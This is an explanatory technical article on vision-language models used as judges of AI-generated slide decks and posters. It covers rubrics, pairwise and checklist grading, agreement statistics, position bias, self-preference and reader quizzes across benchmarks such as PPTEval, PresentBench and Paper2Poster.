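# Vision-language models as judges of generated slides and documents: rubrics, position bias, repeated runs and cross-model checks

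## How a model grades a slide deck or document

In automated document grading, one AI model assesses slide decks, reports or posters made by another AI system. The grading model, called a *judge*, is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Many papers call this a "multimodal large language model" (MLLM). The judge's *rubric* is the written set of grading criteria and what each score means. Researchers use judges to compare slide-making systems. Some of those systems also contain their own judge and fix the problems it finds before the user gets the file.

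### Why the grader needs to see the page

A request for a slide deck has no single right answer. Two competent people who turn the same research paper into ten slides will pick different points and lay them out differently, and both decks may be good. Older automatic measures such as ROUGE and BLEU, which researchers built for summaries and translations, count the words or word sequences that an output shares with a reference text. They give a good deck a lower score if its wording differs from the reference, and they don't detect layout faults such as overlapping text boxes.

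Text overlap and visual judgment can rank slide generators in opposite orders. In *PPTAGENT*, Zheng, Guan and colleagues (2025) compared generators by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the output and reference have in the same order, and by content scores from a VLM judge that received images of the slides. A template-based system had the highest ROUGE-L, 16.76, but a content score of only 2.55 out of 5, while their own system had 14.25 and 3.28. These scores don't show which measure is more accurate. To check the judge, they also had four graduate students rate 250 presentations.

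When a reference slide exists, a program can compare the generated slide with it element by element, as *AutoPresent* (2025) does for text, images and colour. This measures how closely the system reproduced the reference. *AutoPresent* also has separate design scores that don't need a reference.

When there is no reference to compare an output with, a model can be asked to judge the output directly. This method was developed for text, and judging slides requires adding images. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare chatbots' answers to 80 open-ended questions and checked its choices against about 3,000 votes from 58 human labellers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

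### From file to score

A PowerPoint file is a bundle of XML markup that lists every box and its properties. Zheng, Guan and colleagues reproduce one slide whose code runs to 1,006 lines. The first step in grading is therefore to render the file, usually to PDF or to one image per slide, so that the judge receives roughly the image an audience would see. Rendering can introduce errors. If the computer lacks a font, for example, text may overflow a box that it fitted on the author's screen.

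Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Code and Pixels*, spell out the remaining steps in unusual detail. Their paper, from November 2026, presents a slide generator called SlidesWeaver and compares it with three earlier systems. They ran 24 combinations of system and underlying models on 72 requests, or 1,728 generations, and sent one request per deck to the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra. That request held:

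- the original brief, with its topic, audience, goal, success criterion, style, language and slide count;
- a record of the generation, including any failed slides;
- the text extracted from the PowerPoint file;
- a montage, which is a picture of all the slides in order.

It did not name the system that had made the deck. "Blinded" here means only that the name is hidden, so the system's visual habits are still visible.

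The judge gives the deck three whole-number scores from 1 to 5, for visual expressiveness (VE), instruction following and content. The rubric defines what the scores mean. For example, a VE score of 1 is a deck that is visually broken or overwhelmingly text, 3 is adequate with noticeable limits, and 5 is exceptional visual storytelling throughout. The rubric also includes several warnings meant to stop one score from affecting another, such as "Do not let content correctness inflate VE". The judge also marks whether each slide has a severe overlap, severe clipping, or content beyond the edge. It must return all of this as one JSON object, a fixed structure of named fields that a program can check and read.

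A program, rather than the judge, computes the overall layout score as the share of rendered slides that have none of the three defects. If a ten-slide deck has an overlap on slide 3 and both an overlap and clipping on slide 7, its layout score is 0.8. A separate success rate covers slides that failed to render, and the layout score excludes them. Zhou and colleagues then average each measure over the 72 requests. They set the judge's temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each next word, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one, so repeated answers are nearly the same, though not always identical.

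Other studies divide the material differently. *PPTArena* (2025), which tests edits to existing presentations, sends the judge screenshots in batches of five so that it can examine each one closely, along with a list of the changes in the file's code. In PPTEval, the grading part of the PPTAgent work, the judge scores content and design from images of one slide at a time, and scores coherence once for the whole deck from extracted information. A montage shows whether the style is consistent from slide to slide, but a misplaced label may shrink to a few pixels. The judge can see the label when it gets one slide at a time, but then it can't see the sequence of slides.

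### Four ways of asking

Suppose a city wants eight slides that explain its new recycling rules to residents, including a calendar of collection days. Deck A looks good but has no calendar. Deck B is plain and complete, except that a caption on slide 5 runs off the bottom edge. A judge can be asked four kinds of question about these decks.

| Way of asking | Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
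| Pointwise | How good is this deck, from 1 to 5? (once per deck) | A: 4; B: 4 |
| Pairwise | Which of these two decks is better, or is it a tie? | A |
| Listwise | Rank decks A, B, C and D, best first. | A, D, B, C |
| Checklist | Is there a calendar? Is all text inside the slide? (once per deck) | A: no, yes; B: yes, no |

Pointwise scoring takes little compute, since the work grows only with the number of decks. But it can give the same score to decks with quite different faults, as it does for the two decks that got a 4 in the table. Zheng and colleagues also warned in 2023 that absolute scores are likely to shift more than relative choices when the judge model changes.

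Pairwise judging forces the model to choose between two decks, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, because *n* decks make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Comparing all 24 of SlidesWeaver's combinations on 72 requests would take 19,872 comparisons instead of 1,728 scores. Judging each pair in both orders, to guard against position bias (a tendency to favour a deck for its place in the prompt), would double the number of comparisons. Listwise judging puts all the decks in one prompt, which makes the prompt very long.

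A checklist replaces the general question with many small ones. For *PresentBench* (2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues wrote an average of 54 yes/no items for each of 238 slide-making tasks, plus one item per slide on whether it is faithful to the source material. The judge checks each item in a separate call and must cite evidence, such as a slide number. A program calculates the share of items satisfied in each of five dimensions and averages the five shares, so an item counts for more in a dimension with fewer items. With 17 items on visual design and about 11.5 on correctness, one visual item is worth 1.2 points out of 100 and one correctness item 1.7.

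The first broad test of VLM judges, *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), covered three of these four ways. Eleven models judged answers that other models had given to questions about images, which included photographs and charts but no slide decks. Six of the paper's authors supplied the human verdicts. The best judge, GPT-4V, made the same choice as the humans on 77.3% of pairs when ties were excluded and 63.6% when they were included. Its 1–5 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.490 with the human scores (1 would mean that the paired scores fall on a rising straight line). Its rankings had an average edit distance of 0.361 from the human rankings, where 0 is a perfect match. Chen, Chen and colleagues concluded that models came close to people on pairs but fell well short on scores and rankings.

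Small open models much newer than GPT-4V still have weaknesses as judges. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave two such models pairs of answers about an image. In each pair, one answer misstated something visible in the image but was otherwise sound. One model failed to favour the correct answer in 23.5% of cases, and the other in 30.5%.

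### What the agreement figures mean

The three results for GPT-4V are on different scales, so they don't show how much worse it was at scoring than at comparing pairs. Most claims about model judges rest on figures of this kind, and each measure leaves something out.

Percentage agreement is the simplest measure of how often two raters give the same verdict. If people and a judge both check 100 decks for legible text, it is the share of decks on which their verdicts match. It can mislead badly when one verdict is common.

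| | Judge: legible | Judge: not legible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: legible | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| People: not legible | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agreed on 85 of the 100 decks, but the judge missed ten of the fifteen illegible ones. A judge that always answered "legible" would also have scored 85%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is κ = (P − E)/(1 − E), where P is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected if both raters kept their own overall proportions but gave their verdicts at random. Here E is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78, so kappa is 0.07/0.22, or about 0.32. The judge that always answers "legible" gets 0. If both raters had split their verdicts evenly between the two answers, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

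Gaps of this size occur in practice. Among the text judges in *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the highest agreement with human ratings was 79%, while kappa between humans and models ranged from 0.34 to 0.44. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 text judges on the 2023 chatbot questions and found that 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance is unlikely to explain that whole gap, because the percentage leaves out pairs that people called ties, and 85% agreement would give a kappa near 0.78 if three verdicts were equally likely.

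Kappa can mislead when one answer dominates. If people fault three decks in a hundred and the judge faults three different ones, they agree on 94 decks, but kappa is slightly below zero. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes this as the "kappa paradox", in which expected agreement is so close to observed agreement that tiny changes swing the result. Serious defects may well be rare in a set of slides, so the underlying counts need checking before anyone concludes from a low kappa that the judge is useless. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figures for this reason.

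Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, so on a five-point scale it treats a 4 against a 5 the same as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. A one-point difference counts a quarter as much as the maximum four-point difference with linear weights, and a sixteenth as much with quadratic weights. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, even if some skipped items, so it suits a panel of several judges or many runs of one judge. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

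Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the scores. For *n* decks without ties, it is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where d is the difference between a deck's two ranks. With five decks, a judge that swaps two neighbours gets a ρ of 0.9, and one that reverses the top three and swaps the bottom two gets 0.5.

In *PresentBench*, Chen and colleagues had people rank five systems' decks on each of 24 tasks. The checklist reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.532 with the human rankings, compared with 0.303 for PPTEval's 1–5 scores and 0.258 for a model that ranked all five decks at once. The corresponding human figure was 0.664. The checklist's lead may not be due to its format alone, because its questions were also more specific and far more numerous, and it was the only method written for each task.

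### Noise and bias

A judge that scores every deck exactly one point higher than people do still has a perfect Spearman correlation with them. This error is a *bias*, which stays the same when the request is repeated. *Noise* is the part of a verdict that changes from run to run. If a deck deserves a 3 and five identical requests return 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4, the scatter is noise and the extra point in the average is bias. Averaging more runs reduces the noise but not the bias.

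Chen and colleagues found both noise and bias in their 2024 benchmark. When they repeated each request six times, GPT-4V gave the same score in more than half of the runs for only 61.1% of the items, and the same ranking for 41.8%. Google's Gemini was biased towards high marks, giving most answers a score of around 4 and seldom using 1 or 2.

A judge can therefore be consistent and still be poor. For example, one that always picks the first deck in the prompt will give the same verdict every time that prompt is repeated. Norman and colleagues found a milder case in Qwen 3 8B, a small text judge. Its repeated verdicts were almost identical (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but it had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges.

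How much a bias matters depends on how the scores are used. If a judge adds a point to every deck, the claim that a system "scores 4 out of 5" is wrong, but the same system still comes first. Adding a point only to decks from the judge's own model family (one form of self-preference) can change which system wins, and averaging more runs would make that wrong result look more precise without removing the bias.

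## The case for overall scores with procedural safeguards

One approach is to ask a capable general-purpose model to rate a deck's overall quality, and to use procedural safeguards against its errors. The rubric stays short. The judge compares each pair of decks in both orders and answers several times, without being told which system made which deck. A second model then repeats the process.

One reason to use overall scores is that they take fewer requests. Zhou and colleagues graded each SlidesWeaver deck with a single request, while the PresentBench checklist would take about 62 for an eight-slide deck.

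An overall judgement also needs no reference deck, which matters because a good slide can look unlike the reference. In *Personalization as Inverse Planning*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a system called Spire to lay out slides in a user's style. They compared it with a version of their pipeline that ran on OpenAI's o4-mini without this training. On presentations that weren't in Spire's training data, the o4-mini slides looked more like the originals (0.743 against 0.687 on a similarity scale that ends at 1). A VLM judge that didn't see the originals gave Spire's slides the higher average score (0.733 against 0.534). The judge may be wrong, but a good layout scores lower on a similarity measure when it differs from the original.

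The third reason is that some qualities belong to the whole deck. Zheng and colleagues tested a version of PPTAgent that left out structural slides such as openings. Its coherence score fell from 4.48 to 3.45 out of 5, while its content score stayed at 3.28 and its design score barely changed. Grading each slide alone would have missed this drop in coherence. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the coherence scale explicitly rewards background information, which is often on the opening slide.

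### PPTEval's three scores

PPTEval's judge, GPT-4o, scores each slide's content and design, and the whole deck's coherence, from 1 to 5. A program then averages the slide scores.

The published prompts work in two steps. For content, GPT-4o first looks at an image of the slide and describes how much information it holds, whether the language is clear and whether the images fit the topic. For design, it describes the colours, visual elements such as icons and shapes, and anything that makes the slide hard to read. A second prompt gives the judge this description and asks for a reason and a score. For coherence, a model first summarises each slide and extracts details such as the speaker and date, then the judge scores the result. As printed, the scoring prompts contain only these descriptions and summaries, so a fault that the first step leaves out can't lower the score.

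Zheng and colleagues define the content and design scores roughly as follows.

| Score | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad grammar or structure makes the text hard to understand | Conflicting styles make the slide hard to read |
| 2 | No clear focus, awkward wording | Readable, but only black and white |
| 3 | Clear and complete, but no visual aids | Basic colours, but no icons, images or shapes |
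| 4 | Clear and well developed, but the images have little to do with the topic | Harmonious colours and some visual elements, with minor flaws |
| 5 | Clear focus, with text and images that support each other | Harmonious and engaging, with visual elements that add to the appeal |

These definitions favour slides with pictures. A clear slide without a picture can't get more than 3 for content, even if no picture would help. A relevant picture can raise both the content and design scores, which may partly explain why they had a correlation of 0.59.

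The scoring prompts also leave out the user's request. In the recycling example, PPTEval would probably prefer the good-looking deck A, because the judge doesn't know that the deck should have included a calendar.

To check GPT-4o as a judge, Zheng and colleagues had four graduate students grade 50 presentations made by people, 100 from an earlier system and 100 from PPTAgent. The students first scored the slide images separately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.61 for both content and design and 0.54 for coherence. They then discussed their scores and agreed on one. GPT-4o's Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.70 for content, 0.90 for design and 0.55 for coherence.

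The figure for design is very high, but the students used the same scale as the judge. Their agreement shows that GPT-4o applies the scale much as people do, not that an audience would prefer the decks that score well. The mix of decks probably raised the figure too. The earlier systems mostly produced text-heavy slides that scored 2 or 3, so a judge could get a good correlation by telling the types of deck apart, even if it ranked similar decks poorly.

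A given score can also mean different things in different studies. In the PPTAgent study, human-made presentations averaged 4.28 for coherence, slightly below PPTAgent's 4.48. *Paper2Video* (Zhu, Lin and Shou, 2025) used the same three dimensions to grade slides that researchers had made for their conference talks. Those slides averaged 2.73 for coherence, while slides from the paper's own generator, PaperTalker, scored 3.84. The decks differed, and the judge may have too, so a system that reaches human level on one set of slides might be far from it on another.

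### SlidesBench's design scores

SlidesBench, the benchmark in *AutoPresent*, divides design into four scores that need no reference. GPT-4o looks at an image of one slide and rates each from 0 to 5:

- **Text:** a simple, clear title, few words, and a consistent, readable font.
- **Image:** good-quality pictures in reasonable proportions.
- **Layout:** aligned elements with enough margin, no overlaps, and nothing beyond the edge.
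- **Colour:** strong contrast, especially between text and background, and no glaring colours.

Each of these is still an overall judgement. The benchmark then converts the scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

Two people also rated the benchmark's reference slides, and their ratings and GPT-4o's had an intraclass correlation of 73.8% to 85.3% across the four scores. This measure is high when ratings differ much more between slides than between raters of the same slide. But people made all of these slides, and the benchmark's creators picked the decks for their quality, so the check is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o rates the overlapping boxes and cut-off text that slide generators produce.

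Another result in *AutoPresent* suggests that the judge may understate the gap between human and generated slides. People rated slides from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to use them. When the instructions included the images, the human-made slides averaged 3.70, GPT-4o's 2.20 and the AutoPresent model's 2.23. The judge's four scores average about 70 out of 100 for the human-made slides and 67 for GPT-4o's in its better configuration. The gap between human-made and GPT-4o slides is therefore more than a third of the scale in people's ratings but about 3% in the judge's.

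The two questions were different, since a slide can look good and still be useless. The judge's averages also leave out slides whose code failed to run. GPT-4o was grading its own slides, so self-preference could have narrowed the gap. Both PPTEval and SlidesBench tested a 2024 model, so current judges may do better or worse on the same scales.

### Comparing pairs in both orders

Separate scores can also be too close together to show a difference that is obvious to people. In *Design First, Code Later*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their slide generator, DeepSlides, with other systems. A VLM judge gave DeepSlides an average score of 3.78, barely above EvoPresent's 3.69. Twenty volunteers also compared the decks, in random order and with the system names hidden. Against open-source systems, DeepSlides had a win rate of 76.5%, and the next-best system had 9.5%.

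Pairwise judging asks about the difference directly. In PresentArena, one of the tests in *Paper2Video*, the judge compares a generated presentation video with the one that the paper's author recorded. The benchmark has 101 such papers, and the authors' videos average about six minutes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can take video as input, acts as the audience. The prompt asks it to:

1. write one or two sentences about video A, considering its clarity, delivery, visual aids, structure and engagement;
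2. do the same for video B;
3. answer "A", "B" or "Same", with "Same" preferred when it isn't confident.

Zhu and colleagues ask the judge about each pair of videos twice, swapping their order the second time, and average the two verdicts. PaperTalker had a win rate of 17.0% against the human videos, compared with 2.0% for PresentAgent, an earlier system, and just over 1% for two general video generators.

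Zhu and colleagues don't say how they count "Same" verdicts. If "Same" counts as half a win, 17% could mean that PaperTalker won 17% of the comparisons and lost the rest, or that it never won and tied 34%. A few verdicts can also account for a small difference. Without the on-screen presenter and the cursor, PaperTalker's rate was 15.2%, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that the judge favours videos with a presenter. If the test covered all 101 papers, the 1.8-point difference is fewer than four of 202 verdicts.

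Liu and colleagues also judge each pair twice when they compare Spire with other systems, but they give the judge more information: the instruction, the original human-made slide and the two generated slides. The judge compares the generated slides on faithfulness to the requested text, colour, layout and overall aesthetics. The original helps here because the task is to match a user's style. However, this version of the method needs a reference, and the judge may favour a slide for resembling the original rather than for being good.

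### What a win-or-tie rate hides

Liu and colleagues report the share of pairs in which Spire won or tied. On overall aesthetics, Spire's rate against AutoPresent was 72.7% on test slides from presentations whose earlier slides it had trained on. That sounds like a clear lead, but all it establishes is that AutoPresent won 27.3%. The same rate fits very different results:

| Ties, if they were | Spire wins | AutoPresent wins | Spire wins or ties |
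|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.7% | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| 60% | 12.7% | 27.3% | 72.7% |

If more than 45.4% of the pairs were ties, AutoPresent won more often than Spire. This is plausible because the judge rated AutoPresent slightly higher on aesthetics (0.411 against 0.379) when it scored the same systems separately and without the original slide. Perhaps seeing the original changed the judge's preference, or perhaps ties make up much of the 72.7%. Separate figures for wins, ties and losses would show which system won more often.

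The result against PPTAgent is more reliable. Spire won or tied 96.0% of those comparisons on average, and it was also well ahead when the judge scored the systems separately.

Order swaps can make the problem worse. Suppose a judge always picks whichever slide comes first. It will choose Spire in one order and Spire's rival in the other. If a split verdict counts as a tie, every pair is a tie, and both systems get a win-or-tie rate of 100%. Averaging the two verdicts, with half a point for each win, would give each system 50%, which correctly shows no preference.

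Liu and colleagues use this kind of average when they train Spire. A judge reads a written plan for a slide and picks which of two slides fits it better: the original or a deliberately altered copy. The plan's matching score is

R = ½(*o*₁ + *o*₂),

where *o*₁ is 1 if the judge picks the original in the first order and 0 otherwise, and *o*₂ is the same for the second order. A judge that always picks the first slide gives every plan a score of ½. Spire learns nothing from such a judge, but it doesn't learn to prefer the wrong plans either.

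### A full protocol for one pair of decks

Two of the safeguards are hiding the systems' names and randomizing or swapping the order in which the judge sees their outputs. Random order puts each system first in about half of the pairs, so a preference for the first position tends to even out over a large test, though any single verdict may still depend on the order. Swapping checks every pair for this by judging it in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments.

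Repeated runs with a majority vote reduce the effect of an unusual answer. A closed judge may be more capable than an open one, but its developer can change or withdraw it. Using an open judge as well lets anyone keep a copy of that model and repeat its grading later. Two judges from different developers may also have different biases. Later sections examine how well each safeguard works.

The two recycling decks can show how to combine the safeguards. The grader first renders both decks the same way and removes system names, including those in logos, footers and file names. Each request then contains the city's brief, a short rubric and the images of both decks, and asks which deck is better overall or whether they tie. Each judge answers three times with the decks in each order, which makes 2 orders × 3 runs × 2 judges = 12 calls. The verdicts below are invented.

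| Judge | First deck in the prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | A | B | B | A | B |
| Closed | B | B | B | B | B |
| Open | A | A | A | B | A |
| Open | B | B | B | B | B |

The closed judge picks deck B in both orders. The open judge picks whichever deck comes first, so its two majority verdicts disagree and count as a tie. The result is one vote for B and one tie.

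Counting all 12 answers together gives deck B nine and deck A three, which looks decisive even though one judge's preference changed with the order. The grader therefore needs to choose the counting rule before seeing any verdicts. One cautious rule is to declare a winner only if both judges prefer the same deck in both orders, which would leave this pair undecided. The rule must also cover cases where three runs return A, B and a tie.

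Graders also need a rule for decks that fail to generate. When PPTAgent ran entirely on the open model Qwen2-VL, it completed 43% of its tasks. Zheng and colleagues report an average PPTEval score of 3.51 for the completed decks, but 1.50 when each failure counts as zero. In a pairwise test, the grader could count a failed deck as a loss without calling a judge.

Judging one pair takes only twelve calls, though each call includes 16 slide images if both decks have eight slides. A full benchmark that compares four systems with each other on 72 briefs has six pairs per brief, so it takes 5,184 calls. Scoring each deck separately, with the same three runs and two judges, would take 1,728. Comparing one new system with each of the other three would take 2,592, but those three would not be compared directly with each other.

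## The case for checklists and reader quizzes

Checklists and reader quizzes ask many small questions with checkable answers, so anyone can trace a lost point to a particular fault. A verdict that deck B is better than deck A doesn't show what is wrong with deck A.

With a checklist, a judge answers questions about the document, often while also seeing the source material. In a reader quiz, a model answers questions about the subject using only the document, and a program compares its answers with a key. A checklist can cover anything from spelling to colour, while a quiz tests only whether the document conveys its information.

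### Writing the items

PresentBench, which Chen and colleagues released in March 2026, is a detailed example of a checklist for slides. Each of its 238 tasks includes a long instruction and source material that averages 34 pages. One task asks for 21 to 35 lecture slides on a textbook chapter about data storage. Some of its checklist items would suit almost any deck, such as whether every word is spelled correctly. Others apply only to this chapter, such as whether the slides contrast ASCII and Unicode, two systems for encoding text.

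Each item should check one property, so that a "no" identifies one fault. PresentBench doesn't always follow this rule. One item about mass storage covers three kinds of device and four measures of performance. The judge has to answer "no" when a deck only partly meets an item, so a deck that omits one of these seven points loses as much credit as one that omits them all. Combining points also makes an item harder to pass. A deck with an independent 90% chance of covering each point has only a 48% chance of covering all seven.

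Items about the whole deck are strict in the same way. One misspelled word in 35 slides fails the spelling item, and fifty more don't change the result.

Items written for one task can check details that a general rubric can't. A checklist for the recycling brief, for example, would include an item about the calendar. But these items take a lot of work to write. Chen and colleagues designed PresentBench's items on required content by hand, with about 24 per task and some 5,700 in all.

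Material written by hand can also contain mistakes. The instruction for the data-storage lecture asks for a narrative "starting from early space exploration", which presumably came from another task. One of the lecture's checklist items requires the textbook's method for finding the negative of a binary number and rules out "invert and add 1" alone, although that method gives the same result. The item makes sense as a test of faithfulness to the chapter, but a deck with a correct explanation could fail it.

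The judge should also give evidence that a person can check. According to the subtitle of slide 8 in one published example, a study evaluated 21 models. The judge answered "no" and cited a table in the source that lists 19. A person can check that verdict in a minute, but would have to reread the deck to check a content score of 3 out of 5. However, PresentBench's prompt requires an explanation only when the answer is "no", so when the judge misses a fault, there may be no explanation to check.

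Chen and colleagues send each item in a separate call to make the judge's task easier. This also keeps the answer to one item from influencing the next. Their experiments don't compare this method with putting all the items in one request. It is also expensive, because grading the eight systems they tested takes over 100,000 calls. A few items, such as counting the slides, need only a short program instead of a judge.

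Criteria that apply to many decks take less work to write. For *SlideGuard*, Butakov, Khodorchenko and colleagues (2026) worked with subject experts on criteria for graduate students' presentations, covering visual design, narrative and argument. A VLM scores each deck against the criteria and justifies its scores. The tool stores its results, so regrading a deck after small edits is quicker. On 150 human-annotated decks, it found most of the problems that experts had identified. It did better on structure and visuals than on subjective matters such as the quality of the research. Splitting a question into smaller ones helps most when experts can say exactly what to look for.

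### From answers to a score

PresentBench groups its items into five dimensions. The last column below has the average scores of Google's NotebookLM, which can turn documents into slides.

| Dimension | What it checks | Items per task | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | Clear theme, logical order, concise and correct language | 13.0 | 81.0 |
| Visual design | Consistent style, legible text, no overlaps, suitable charts | 17.0 | 62.8 |
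| Completeness | The deck includes the required content | 12.6 | 67.8 |
| Correctness | The required content matches the source | 11.5 | 56.0 |
| Fidelity | Everything on the slide comes from the source | One per slide | 45.1 |

In symbols, the dimension scores and the overall score are:

*sᵢ* = (1/*Nᵢ*) Σⱼ *sᵢⱼ*  and  *s* = (1/5) Σᵢ *sᵢ*,

where *sᵢⱼ* is 1 if the deck meets item *j* of dimension *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *Nᵢ* is the number of items in that dimension. For NotebookLM, this gives (81.0 + 62.8 + 67.8 + 56.0 + 45.1)/5 = 62.5 out of 100. That was the highest score of the eight systems. Manus came second with 57.8, and Qwen's slide tool came last with 35.9. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, is also a Google model, so self-preference may have helped NotebookLM.

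Chen and colleagues converted PPTEval's ratings of the same decks to a 100-point scale and found that they were higher than PresentBench's scores. They see the lower scores as a sign that PresentBench finds more faults, but some of the difference comes from its scoring rules. A partly met item counts as a "no", and their published scoring code also gives zero to any response without a "yes" in the required format. A score of 62.5 therefore can't show on its own how good a deck is, but it can help to compare systems tested the same way.

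Even when items within a dimension have equal weights, some faults lower the score more than others. A deck that leaves out a required topic can fail both a completeness item and a correctness item, losing about 3.3 points in total. In the data-storage checklist, a deck with no charts, diagrams or tables automatically gets a "no" on three visual items and loses 3.5 points, whether or not it needed them.

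### What the human rankings reward

Chen and colleagues compared scores from the full checklist with people's rankings of decks from five systems and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.532. They then recalculated the scores using only some of the dimensions.

| Dimensions in the score | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.532 |
| All except fidelity | 0.673 |
| All except correctness | 0.554 |
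| All except fundamentals | 0.490 |
| All except completeness | 0.477 |
| All except visual design | 0.453 |
| Only fundamentals and visual design | 0.629 |
| Only completeness, correctness and fidelity | 0.319 |

In the published table, the labels for the last two results contradict the tick marks beside them. The version above follows the tick marks, which fit the other results better.

Leaving out fidelity raised the correlation to 0.673. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the raters' speed. Raters typically ranked five decks within about three minutes, or 36 seconds per deck, which is enough time to notice a crowded layout but hardly enough to check numbers against a 34-page source.

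The way fidelity is scored may also play a part, because a slide with little content has less room for errors. Qwen's decks had the lowest completeness score of the eight systems, 29.7, but their fidelity score of 44.6 was almost the same as NotebookLM's. Gamma had the highest fidelity score, 54.1, but scored only 22.6 for visual design. Across the whole benchmark, Gamma's average is higher than Doubao's when fidelity is included (49.2 to 48.0) and lower when it is left out (47.9 to 51.4). People who dislike plain or incomplete decks might disagree with the fidelity scores even if they had hours to check the facts.

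Most of the checklist's advantage in this study seems to come from splitting up general questions about presentation rather than from its task-specific items. Fundamentals and visual design, which consist mostly of general questions, had a correlation of 0.629 on their own. The three dimensions that depend on the source had a correlation of 0.319, about the same as PPTEval's 0.303. Raters who don't check facts can't show whether the task-specific items check them correctly. Testing that would require raters who had read the source.

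### When one error should decide the result

A checklist can hide a serious error among many small successes. Suppose the recycling brief has ten items in each of the first four dimensions and eight for fidelity, one per slide. One deck is excellent except that its calendar has the wrong collection days, so it fails one correctness item and one fidelity item. Another has the right days but fails three visual items because of a mismatched font, a crowded slide and an irrelevant icon.

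| Dimension | Wrong collection days | Three design flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 100 | 100 |
| Visual design | 100 | 70 |
| Completeness | 100 | 100 |
| Correctness | 90 | 100 |
| Fidelity | 87.5 | 100 |
| **Overall** | **95.5** | **94.0** |

The deck that gives residents the wrong bin collection day gets the higher score. Unequal weights can change this. If the calendar item counts five times as much as any other correctness item, the first deck's correctness score falls to 64.3 and its overall score to 90.4. But a deck with the right days and five design flaws would still score lower, at 90.0.

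A gating rule, which PresentBench does not use, requires a deck to meet certain essential items to pass, however well it scores on the rest. In the simplest form, the final score is *g* × *s*, where *s* is the score before gating and *g* is 1 if the deck meets every essential item and 0 if it fails any. A milder version caps the score of a deck that fails, for example at 50.

Gates also give the judge's mistakes more weight. If a judge wrongly fails good decks on each essential item 5% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, six gates will reject about 26% of good decks. So a checklist should have few gates, and a program or a person should confirm each failure where possible.

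Gates are particularly useful when a system has to decide whether to hand over a file. *ResearchStudio-Reel* (2026), which turns a research paper into a poster, a video and a blog post, notes that several earlier poster systems use VLM scores to evaluate posters, but not to decide whether they are ready for release. Its own poster tool checks the rendered result and puts it in a category instead of rating its quality.

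### Quizzes for model readers

The answer to a checklist item still depends on the judge's opinion of the document. A quiz avoids this by having an answer key. For the recycling deck, one question could be which day the city collects paper in a certain district. A reader given only deck A, which has no calendar, wouldn't find the answer.

In *Paper2Poster*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2025) use this method to test conference posters that AI systems made from research papers. For their PaperQuiz, OpenAI's o3 writes 100 four-option questions about each paper. Half are verbatim questions, whose answers appear almost word for word in the paper, and half are interpretive questions about its broader meaning. *Any2Poster* (2026) applies a similar quiz to posters made from papers and other sources, including web pages and videos. Its verbatim questions test whether a reader can recover details such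 as numbers and dataset names, and its interpretive questions test whether the poster conveys the main contribution and its implications.

In PaperQuiz, six VLMs, three closed and three open, answer questions about a poster from an image of it. The prompt tells them to use no outside knowledge and to say which part of the poster supports each answer, or to reply "NA" if the poster doesn't contain enough information. The raw score is the percentage of correct answers.

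This score favours documents that include everything. The full papers scored 66.1, the authors' own posters 59.2, and posters from Pang and colleagues' system, PosterAgent, 58.2 when it ran on GPT-4o. They therefore adjust the score for length:

adjusted score = raw score × (1 + 1/max(1, *L*/*W*)),

where *L* is the length of the poster's text and *W* is the median length of the human-made posters. A poster no longer than the median gets twice its raw score, and one that is twice as long gets 1.5 times. The full papers get only slightly more than their raw score, 71.5.

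Pang and colleagues write that the authors' posters came first after this adjustment, but PosterAgent scored higher in the paper's results, with 116.1 against 111.8. The length factor explains the change, because about half of the authors' posters are longer than the authors' median and lose part of the bonus, while PosterAgent's posters get almost all of it. The order of the two depends on how much the formula's designers chose to reward brevity.

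Liang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SlideGen*, adapted the quiz to slide decks. For their version, SlideQA, GPT-4o writes 50 verbatim and 50 interpretive questions about each paper. Again, three closed and three open models answer them, this time using the slides and speaker notes. The score is

*s* = (1/600) Σ *r*,

where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers all 600 combinations of question and reader. SlideQA doesn't adjust for length.

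Liang and colleagues also had a GPT-4o judge rate the decks' design from 1 to 5, using PPTEval's criteria. These are the results for five ways of making slides with GPT-4o:

| Method | SlideQA | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SlideGen | 82.9 | 4.28 |
| Slides as web pages (HTML) | 78.7 | 2.76 |
| PosterAgent, adapted for slides | 72.1 | 3.48 |
| PPTAgent | 56.1 | 3.24 |
| Slides as generated images | 50.2 | 3.09 |

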